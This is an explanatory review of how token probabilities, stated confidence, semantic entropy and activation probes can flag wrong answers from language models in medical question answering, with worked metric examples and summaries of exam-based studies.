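# Can Model-Internal Error Signals Stand In for Domain Experts in High-Stakes Question Answering?

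## What the signals are and what experts do

Language models are programs that write text one small piece at a time, and people now ask them medical, legal and financial questions. In November 2026, OpenAI released versions of its models set up for clinical questions (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). A wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one, so hospitals, law firms and banks that want to rely on the answers need experts to check them, which is slow and expensive.

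Researchers hope to save some of that time with *internal error signals*, which are numbers taken from a model's own computation that predict whether its answer is wrong. Some signals come from the probabilities the model gives to the words it writes. Others come from its *activations*, also called hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers it computes while producing those words. If a signal reliably identified the wrong answers, experts could review only those.

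### Four jobs around one system

If a hospital pharmacy lets nurses ask a model questions about drugs, its pharmacists have four jobs involving the system. A signal that helps with one job may not help with another.

One job is *grading*, in which the pharmacists read a few hundred past answers and mark each one right or wrong. Nobody can train an error detector, or test whether it works, without such marks. Cheaper substitutes, such as an exam's answer key or a second language model acting as judge, don't all measure the same thing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that researchers count answers as correct by different rules, such as an exact match with a reference text or an equivalent meaning. Papers often don't state which rule they used, but researchers compare their results anyway. A pharmacist would probably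 be stricter than either rule, since an answer can give the reference dose and still fail because it leaves out a warning about kidney disease.

Somebody also has to *set the threshold*, the score above which an answer goes out without review. They need graded answers to the pharmacy's own questions, and they have to decide what rate of wrong answers the hospital can tolerate. Statistical methods can then certify that a threshold keeps errors below that rate.

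*Checking* is the daily work, such as when a pharmacist reads an answer before a nurse acts on it. Error signals are most directly relevant to this job because the pharmacist gets a score with the answer or soon after it, and can skip the answers that score well.

Finally, the expert's job includes *deciding* cases that a model should not decide. For example, suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin is in severe pain, and every available painkiller carries some risk. The doctor has to examine the patient, ask what matters to them and take responsibility for the choice. A low error score on the model's suggestion does not show that a model should make that choice.

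Most experiments on error signals address one or two of these jobs. Some test whether a score separates right from wrong exam answers, which provides evidence about checking, but they rely on an answer key for the grading. Others count how many local labels are needed to set a threshold, but don't address who should decide the hard cases.

### From activations to token probabilities

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with freely downloadable weights, the vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. The vector after a given layer is called the hidden state, written *h*.

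After the last layer the model rescales *h* to a standard size and multiplies it by a large matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The product is one raw score per token, called a *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If only three tokens could come next, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next token.

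Each step on this route discards information. The rescaling removes the vector's length, so two hidden states that point in the same direction but differ in length produce the same prediction. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Liang and colleagues build their survey on the observation that the hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine how likely the model is to express each possible meaning, and that neither step can be reversed. Any score that can be computed from the token probabilities can therefore also be computed from the hidden state. Whether the discarded information includes anything useful about errors is an empirical question.

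### The families of signal

The simplest signals use token probabilities directly. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. If every token has a probability of 95%, a twenty-token answer has a probability of 36% and a sixty-token answer about 5%, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities (called "log probabilities" or "logprobs" in technical documentation) over the answer.

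A related measure, *entropy*, uses the probabilities p of all possible tokens at each step: H = −Σ p ln p. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. In the three-token example, entropy is 0.83, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens.

Both measures combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. In an example from Liang and colleagues, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Both measures can therefore show high uncertainty when the alternatives are just two phrasings of a true answer.

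One way around this is to ask the model how certain it is. *Stated confidence* is the certainty score it gives in reply, in words or numbers, such as "90% sure". Users can get this score without special access to the model. But the model generates it token by token, like any other text, and the score may not match the model's underlying probabilities.

*P(True)* combines asking the model about its answer with reading its token probabilities. The user shows the model the question and its own answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false. The signal is the probability the model gives to the word "true". Because this signal comes from a single token, the answer's length and phrasing matter less. The method measures the model's own assessment of its answer, so a model that has learned something false may repeat the error when it assesses the answer.

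Another signal is agreement among repeated answers. The user asks the model the same question, say, ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers match. Eight matching answers out of ten suggest more certainty than four. Because the same answer can be worded in different ways, a program first has to group the answers by meaning. *Semantic entropy*, the best-known measure of this kind, does this. Repetition multiplies the computation needed for each question. It also misses errors that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers show the same agreement as ten correct ones.

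All the signals so far are *output-level signals*, meaning that they require no activations. A *probe* does require them. It is a small classifier that takes the hidden state and returns the probability that the answer is wrong. The linear version has the formula

p(wrong) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The sigmoid function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. With a toy hidden state of (1, 2, −1), weights of (1.2, −0.5, 0.3) and *b* = −0.4, the total is −0.5 and the estimated chance of error is 38%.

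Researchers learn the weights from graded answers. They run the model on many questions and save the hidden state from a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer. They label each state 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. Logistic regression, a standard procedure, then finds the *w* and *b* whose predicted probabilities best fit the labels. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, so with only a few hundred labelled answers it can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers add a penalty on large weights to reduce this risk.

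This is why grading is hard to avoid. A probe learns whatever distinguishes answers marked wrong from those marked right, so if a careless judge did the marking, the probe learns the judge's mistakes too. Liang and colleagues describe a trade-off between probes, which need labelled data and training, and methods that compare repeated answers, which need more sampling.

### Ranking and calibration

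A score can be good in two largely unrelated ways. It can rank wrong answers ahead of right ones for review, and it can be accurate as a probability.

The usual measure for the queue is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

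AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and at some threshold a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 40 errors and 95 correct answers. A pharmacist who reviews only the flagged answers reads 135 instead of 1,000, but 10 wrong answers still go out.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

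ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't involve grouping answers. Lower is better for both measures.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A reports 80% confidence every time. Model B reports 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong.

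| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on right answers | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 80% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ECE (ten groups of equal width) | 0 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to review. Model B is badly overconfident, yet it is always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, which makes it the better model for this purpose. Both ECE and the Brier score are better for model A, so a hospital that used either to choose a model for selecting answers to review would choose the wrong one. ECE also depends on how the confidence scores are grouped. Ten groups of equal width put 95% and 99% together, and narrower groups that separated them would raise model B's ECE to 0.20.

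Model B's fault is also easier to repair. Once somebody has graded a sample of its answers, a simple conversion table can turn 99% into "almost certainly right" and 95% into "almost certainly wrong". No conversion can help model A, because it gives every answer the same score. The signal itself must therefore rank answers well, but calibration can be added afterwards by grading more answers.

Ranking turns into practice through *selective prediction*: the system releases the answers whose confidence passes a threshold and withholds the rest. *Coverage* is the share it releases. With a threshold of 97%, model B has a coverage of 80% and no errors among the released answers. Model A has only two settings, releasing everything with 20 errors in it or releasing nothing. A coverage figure means little without the error rate that goes with it. (In conformal prediction, a statistical method for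 attaching guarantees to predictions, the same word means how often a set of candidate answers includes the true one.)

### Who can read which signal

An organisation can read a model's activations only if it runs the model itself or has someone else run it and provide that access. In practice this means using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download. Companies that sell access to closed models have lately returned little besides text.

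OpenAI has restricted access to log probabilities in stages. According to its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, the model returns them only when the user sets its reasoning effort to "none". Requests for them fail at any other setting, and always fail with the original GPT-5 models. A user of GPT-5.4 must therefore choose between log probabilities and extended reasoning, and most people would presumably choose the reasoning for a hard clinical question. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities. One of the new healthcare configurations uses this model, so a hospital that adopts it should not count on getting them.

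Google once promoted token log probabilities as a Gemini feature in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, which gives developers code to print them next to the alternatives the model did not choose. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt later reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities but the newer models did not. Someone replied that the omission is intended for the whole 3.X series. The thread does not cover Gemini 4.

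Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log probabilities and leaves that field of the response empty. It also returns exactly one answer per call, so measuring agreement between answers requires repeated calls. Recent Claude models reject any temperature (the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen) below 1, and GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperatures. Developers can still measure agreement on these services, but only at the randomness the provider has chosen.

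| Signal | What the user needs | On closed services |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, entropy | Log probabilities | Some older models, sometimes only with reasoning off |
| P(True) | The probability of "true" | As above; repeated true-or-false verdicts can approximate it |
| Stated confidence | Text | Yes |
| Agreement among answers | Several answers per question | Yes, at the cost of the extra calls |
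| Probe | Activations and graded answers | No |

A hospital can partly work around the limitation in the last row by feeding a closed model's answer to an open model and applying a probe to the open model's activations. But the open model didn't write the answer, so its activations may contain no information about the closed model's uncertainty.

An experiment by Liang and colleagues gives a first idea of how much a user loses without activations. They trained classifiers to predict whether answers from three open models of seven or eight billion parameters were correct. The classifiers first used only features of how twenty sampled answers spread over different meanings, then also token probabilities, and finally hidden states as well. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.922 to 0.929 and then to 0.965. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the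 same questions, it rose from 0.893 to 0.899 and then to 0.907. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the hidden states added at most 0.004 for any model that gained from them.

Adding the hidden states to the baseline of twenty samples per question helped, but usually not much. That baseline takes a lot of compute, and a hospital that can generate only one answer per question might find a probe more valuable than these differences suggest. For the Qwen model, the only one examined at different confidence levels, the hidden states helped most on *confident errors*, wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability. Those are the errors a hospital would most like to catch, since all the signals that take less compute tend to miss them. However, the models were small by current standards, and trivia questions have short, checkable answers, which clinical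 questions often lack.

Running an open model also has a drawback, because the best open models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

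Using an open model that lags three or four months behind a closed one makes sense if a probe catches dangerous answers that the closed model would let through, but not if the closed model would have given fewer of them to begin with. Both indices measure general ability, so a pharmacy can't use either to determine which case applies. To find out, its pharmacists would have to grade both models' answers to questions their own nurses ask.

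## Token probabilities and stated confidence on medical exam questions

Medical licensing exams come with an official answer to every question, so researchers can test error signals on thousands of answers without paying doctors to grade them. The most direct comparison of token probability with stated confidence comes from Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They used the US part of MedQA, a public collection of licensing-exam questions. (Their paper puts the number of questions at 2,487 in some places and 2,522 in others.)

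Nine models had to answer each question in a fixed sentence that gave the letter of the answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers compared that score with the probability the model assigned to the letter. They ran the main test in mid-2024, and all nine models are now several generations old, so the absolute figures are out of date. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, and Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 56.5% correctly. The test did not include Claude or Gemini because users could not get log probabilities from either at the time.

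| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right answers released | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 71% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 79% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 64% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 66% | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 44% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 67% | 27% |
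| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 62% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 60% | 19% |

The last two columns assume that a system releases every answer whose token probability passes the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones for that model. Token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence in all nine cases, by 0.14 to 0.26.

For GPT-4o, these percentages mean that about 277 of 2,522 answers were wrong. With the token-probability threshold, doctors would review about 713 answers and find 241 of the errors, leaving 36 to be released without review. With the best threshold on stated confidence, they would review about 968 answers and miss 72 errors. Using token probability would therefore reduce the number of answers they review by about a quarter and halve the number of errors they miss. The real reductions would probably be smaller, because the researchers chose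 each threshold on the same questions they tested it on. The best token threshold for GPT-4o rounds to 100%, so a screen that showed whole percentages would hide the difference between answers to release and answers to review.

### Why the letter's probability ranked better

The stated scores hardly varied. They were usually multiples of five, and every model's median was between 90 and 100, with GPT-3.5's at 100. Many right and wrong answers therefore had the same score, which pulled the AUROC towards 0.5. Token probabilities also clustered near 100%, but when the answer was wrong, the models often spread the probability over several answer letters. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people exaggerate their certainty in writing, while gaps in a model's knowledge cause it to spread the probability over the letters. This explanation fits their results, but they did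 not test it.

The format also helped, because a single letter stands for the whole answer and problems with wording or length don't arise. The entropy of the letter's distribution worked as well as its probability, with an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o in both cases. Perplexity, which covers every token of the reply, did worse, with 0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of those tokens belonged to the fixed sentence, and their probabilities presumably had little to do with the medical content.

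In larger models, the two signals were closer in calibration but not in how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence. Its calibration error was below 10% for both signals, while Phi-3-Mini's exceeded 40%, and some of the larger models had stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But GPT-4o's two signals differed by 0.17 in AUROC, as much as those of Llama 3.1 8B. Assigning 89% confidence to every GPT-4o answer would give a Brier score of 0.098, so the 0.10 for stated confidence is no evidence that it separates right answers from wrong ones.

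Token probability also ranked answers better than stated confidence did on exams from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China, although it was little better than guessing for the smallest models on the mainland Chinese questions (0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine. On exam questions in English, the two signals were about equally well calibrated, but stated confidence ranked answers less well. On questions in African languages, stated confidence was worse in both calibration and ranking.

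Token probabilities can still be far too high. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model gave a probability above 99% on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. The usual fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by one number before the softmax. Researchers choose the number that makes the probabilities best fit a set of graded answers. For example, if one option's logit is 9 higher than each of the other three options' logits, its probability is 99.96%. Dividing the logits by 8.7, one of the values fitted for Qwen, lowers that probability to 48%.

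Scaling removed most of the calibration error in that experiment, but a second model, Jais, ended up with nearly the same confidence on almost every question and an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.60.

Whether token probability or stated confidence performs better can also depend on the prompt used when computing the probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models to general knowledge questions and computed the probability of each answer after different prompts. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Changing the prompt clearly reversed which signal was better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Bentegeac's team read the probability as the model wrote its answer, which favours token probability.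 A researcher who stored the answers and scored them later after a different prompt might conclude that stated confidence was better.

### Stated confidence across models

Closed models now rarely return token probabilities, so it matters how useful stated confidence is. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to divide 100% among the four options of each exam question. The 655 original questions covered internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 reworded each one twice, bringing the total to 1,965.

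GPT-4o's average confidence was 64% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. No model had a gap of more than six points, and Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong. If GPT-4o's scores followed a bell curve, its five-point gap would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.60.

The weaker models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B averaged about 76% confidence with 46% accuracy, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence with 74% accuracy. GPT-4o was underconfident here, although its median stated confidence in the Bentegeac experiment was at least 90. The two experiments used different questions, but the instructions probably mattered too. When a model has to divide 100 points among four options, any points it gives to the others reduce the score of its top-rated option.

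In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and asked each model for its confidence in a second prompt, after it had answered.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
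| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worse calibrated. Calibration error, averaged over the models, ranged from 0.041 on skin diseases to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. With 100 questions per specialty, chance alone can produce an error of a few hundredths, so the skin disease result is about as low as this test could show, but the preventive medicine result is too high to be explained by chance alone.

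These results look much better than those of Omar's team, but Boie and colleagues measured only calibration, not whether stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Other tests of GPT-5 have given conflicting results on ranking. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, its stated confidence did not correlate significantly with correctness. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.919, but GPT-5 got only about six of the 108 questions wrong, so different confidence scores on one or two of those errors would have changed the result a lot.

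Models from 2026 separate right answers from wrong ones better than older models do, but they are still overconfident. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to state a probability for each option on 1,373 questions from MetaMedQA, a version of MedQA with some unanswerable questions added. With medium reasoning, it got 82.7% right, and its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80, clearly above GPT-4o's 0.70 on a different set of questions. But it gave a probability of at least 90% to 180 of its 237 wrong answers. A doctor who reviewed only the answers below 90% would read 93 answers and find 57 of the 237 errors.

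Many of the confident errors seem to come from the added questions. For 162 of the added questions, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", sometimes because the question concerned an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6% of these 162, so they account for roughly 148 of its 237 errors. Ordinary exams don't test abstaining, which is a separate skill from ranking answers.

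The same experiment included Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI that writes no text and returns a probability for each option on a user-supplied list. Its probabilities had a higher AUROC than GPT-6 Sol's (0.845) and less than half the calibration error (0.063 against 0.146). Only 48 of its 346 wrong answers had a probability of 90% or more. But when the researchers accepted roughly the most confident half of each model's answers, 93.9% of Jev's and 94.2% of GPT-6 Sol's were right. Jev's better signal only made up for its lower overall accuracy (74.8%).

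The same probability can correspond to different error rates in different decision models. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models on MedQA in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the error rate was 1.7% for the best model and 12.8% for the worst. If a hospital changed models but kept a 90% threshold for releasing answers, the error rate among released answers could be about seven times as high.

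Nobody has published an equally complete comparison of token probability and stated confidence for a current closed model. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested log probabilities from GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off, but they got an incomplete set. Extended reasoning would complicate the comparison because the model has usually reached an answer before it writes the answer letter. The letter may then have a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

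### Differences between specialties and question types

An average over a whole exam can hide areas where a signal fails. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such areas across eleven clinical specialties and six question types, using ten open models and a few from OpenAI. The 1,810 questions were multiple-choice, but the models gave a written answer along with the letter, and the researchers computed token scores over the full text.

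In this format token scores lost their advantage. Average token probability, and a related score based on the likelihood of the whole answer, both ranked and calibrated poorly for most models. The best signal was agreement among ten sampled answers, as an earlier study of older models had also found. Testoni and Calixto therefore used agreement for their comparison of specialties. These are some of the results for GPT-4.1:

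| Specialty | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 94% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 145 | 89% | 0.90 |
| Paediatrics | 145 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Gastroenterology | 145 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 93% | 0.71 |
| Speech and language pathology | 130 | 31% | 0.50 |

A model's accuracy in a specialty is a poor guide to how well the signal detects its errors there. GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate in cardiology and gastroenterology, but agreement among its answers identified errors much better in cardiology. Some of the differences between specialties may be due to chance, since 94% accuracy on 106 clinical psychology questions leaves only six or seven errors to rank.

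In speech and language pathology, every model, from the smallest to GPT-4.1, got between 27% and 35% of the questions right, when guessing would give 25%. The answer key may be faulty, since a model that scores 94% in clinical psychology should do better than that even if the questions are unusually hard. If so, no signal could have done well, because the labels would not show which answers were wrong. A speech therapist could find out whether the key is faulty by reading a few dozen of the questions.

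The models were most accurate on definitions and least accurate on procedures and operations. The signal also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the question types where the models made more errors. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, was the most accurate on procedures, at 71.5%, but had the worst ranking and calibration there. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the best ranking on all six question types despite the lowest accuracy. Choosing a model by its exam score would therefore have missed the best error signal.

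For two models that write out their reasoning, Testoni and Calixto tested a signal that takes less compute. They counted the tokens, self-posed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning, then used these counts to fit a regression to graded answers. Longer reasoning was associated with more errors. The resulting score performed nearly as well as agreement among ten answers but required only one answer. In the less common specialties, it worked well for DeepSeek-R1-70B but added little for s1.1-32B. The method also requires the full reasoning text, which closed services often withhold.

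### When patient information arrives in stages

An exam question gives all the information about a patient at once, whereas a doctor in a consultation starts with a complaint and has to ask for the rest. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) imitated a consultation by giving models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of the information in a case. At each stage the model wrote a diagnosis without being given options, and the researchers used up to 27 methods to estimate confidence in it. The cases came from DDXPlus (synthetic patients), MediTOD (dialogues between doctors and patients) and MedQA with its answer options removed.

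Accuracy rose steadily as the information came in, but many confidence scores did not keep pace. For Llama 3.1, the correlation between average accuracy and perplexity across the six stages was 0.98 on MedQA and 0.51 on DDXPlus. Stated confidence followed accuracy more consistently, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 on the three sets. These correlations rest on six points each, though, and a score that merely counted the words in the case description would also rise along with accuracy. The AUROC is a stricter test. For Llama 3.1, the strongest existing methods of each kind reached these values:

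| Cases | Token probability | Agreement among answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| MediTOD | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| MedQA, no options | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 |

Token measures did best on the exam cases and worst on the dialogues. An example from Ren and colleagues shows one way these measures fail. Llama's tokenizer splits the diagnosis "anticholinergic toxicity" into five tokens. The model gave the first one, "Ant", a low probability, but once it had written that, it gave the others high probabilities. The average token probability of this wrong diagnosis was 0.754. If the first token had a probability of 10% and each of the other four 95%, the average would be 78%, although the model would write the complete diagnosis only 8% of the time.

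The researchers also let the scores control a simulated consultation. The system questioned a virtual patient until its confidence passed a threshold, then gave a diagnosis. With average token probability, it stopped after a mean of 5.2 utterances and was right 24% of the time. With stated confidence, it continued for 25 utterances and was right 36% of the time. These results show how a score that starts too high can end the consultation before the system asks the questions that would have corrected its diagnosis. They may not be the best each signal could achieve, because a different threshold would have changed when the system stopped.

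Ren's team built MedConf to address this. It looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and checks which ones the patient has reported, denied or not mentioned. The model then states a confidence based on that comparison. MedConf also reached 36% accuracy, in about 18 utterances. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80 across the models and case sets, which is better than the existing methods, but it still gave many wrong diagnoses higher confidence than right ones.

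The method tries to measure whether the information given is enough to support a confident answer, which an ordinary error signal leaves out. Stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever could indicate food poisoning, appendicitis or a urinary tract infection. If a model happened to name the right one, an exam would count its high confidence as justified, but a doctor would still want to ask more questions before acting on the answer.

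### What the exam format supplies

Exams make error signals easier to test and use, though even exams with an official answer key need checking. Freyer's team flagged 108 of the 1,273 MedQA questions because the questions might refer to an image that the models never saw. Many exam questions have also been on the internet for years, so a model may give a high probability to an answer it has memorised. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) checks for this by reporting separate measurements for a Spanish exam held after the tested models were released.

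The best models also now make few errors on medical exams. The best system in Freyer's experiment got 96.9% of MedQA right, which leaves 40 wrong answers. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95% on Japan's national medical exam. With so few errors, researchers need many more questions to tell whether a signal is good or just did well by chance, and the remaining errors may differ from those models make in practice.

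The answer options are perhaps the biggest help. They guarantee that one of four or five letters is correct and let the model give its whole answer in a single token. A nurse who asks whether a patient can take ibuprofen supplies no options, so the system has to score a written reply. Token probabilities did poorly at this in work by Testoni and Calixto and by Ren's team. The nurse also may not mention that the patient is on warfarin, in which case even a reply that correctly answers the question as asked could harm the patient.

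## Semantic entropy checked by obstetricians and gynaecologists

Semantic entropy compares repeated answers by meaning, so it also suits questions without answer options, like those a nurse would type. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In a later study, specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology checked how well it finds wrong answers.

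### From ten answers to one number

A program samples several answers to the question, usually ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that in the context of the question neither could be true without the other. A language model makes these comparisons. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of meaning *c*. The full version estimates it from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. The *discrete* version uses the share of answers in the group, so it needs only text.

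Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes named G12C and sometimes G12D. If ten answers all name G12C, however they phrase it, there is one group with a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. Now suppose six answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names G12V:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

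The maximum score for ten answers is 2.30, reached when no two agree. A high score indicates that the model is unsure, but its most common answer can still be correct, as it is in the 6–3–1 case.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts every phrasing separately, and 0.698 for P(True). GPT-4 graded the answers against reference answers.

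### The specialist exam

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, took the method to the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o, the model they tested, is unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and kept 1,670 of 1,824. (The preprint gives a total of 1,644, but its counts of 1,080 knowledge questions and 590 reasoning questions add up to 1,670.)

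GPT-4o answered each question ten times, grouped the answers, and marked them against the official ones. By its own marking, it got about half of the questions right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, and its discrete version had 0.75. Perplexity, which is low when a model gives its own words high probabilities, had 0.62. Semantic entropy scored higher than perplexity on both Part One of the exam, which mostly tests knowledge (0.77 against 0.66), and Part Two, which mostly tests clinical reasoning (0.73 against 0.59).

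Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.71, presumably because the answers varied less. Claude does not accept temperatures below 1, but this is not an obstacle to the method because it performed better at 1.0.

Three certified specialists then assessed the answers to 105 randomly selected questions. Measured against their assessments, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.00), while that of perplexity was 0.57. Penny-Dimri and colleagues later published the study in *The Lancet Obstetrics, Gynaecology, & Women's Health*, with the same values of 0.76 and 0.97.

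### Why the figure rose

An AUROC of 0.76 means that, in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher semantic entropy. At 0.97 this happens in about 3% of pairs, so a hospital would want to know which figure is more reliable.

The low end of the confidence interval is still far above 0.76, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the rise. The preprint's breakdown by number of groups may help explain it. It shows how often each grader approved the largest group of answers and the single answer with the lowest perplexity.

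| Groups | Largest group, specialists | Largest group, GPT-4o | Lowest-perplexity answer, specialists | Lowest-perplexity answer, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | 57% | 86% |
| 2 | 11% | 32% | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 13% | 7% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 13% |
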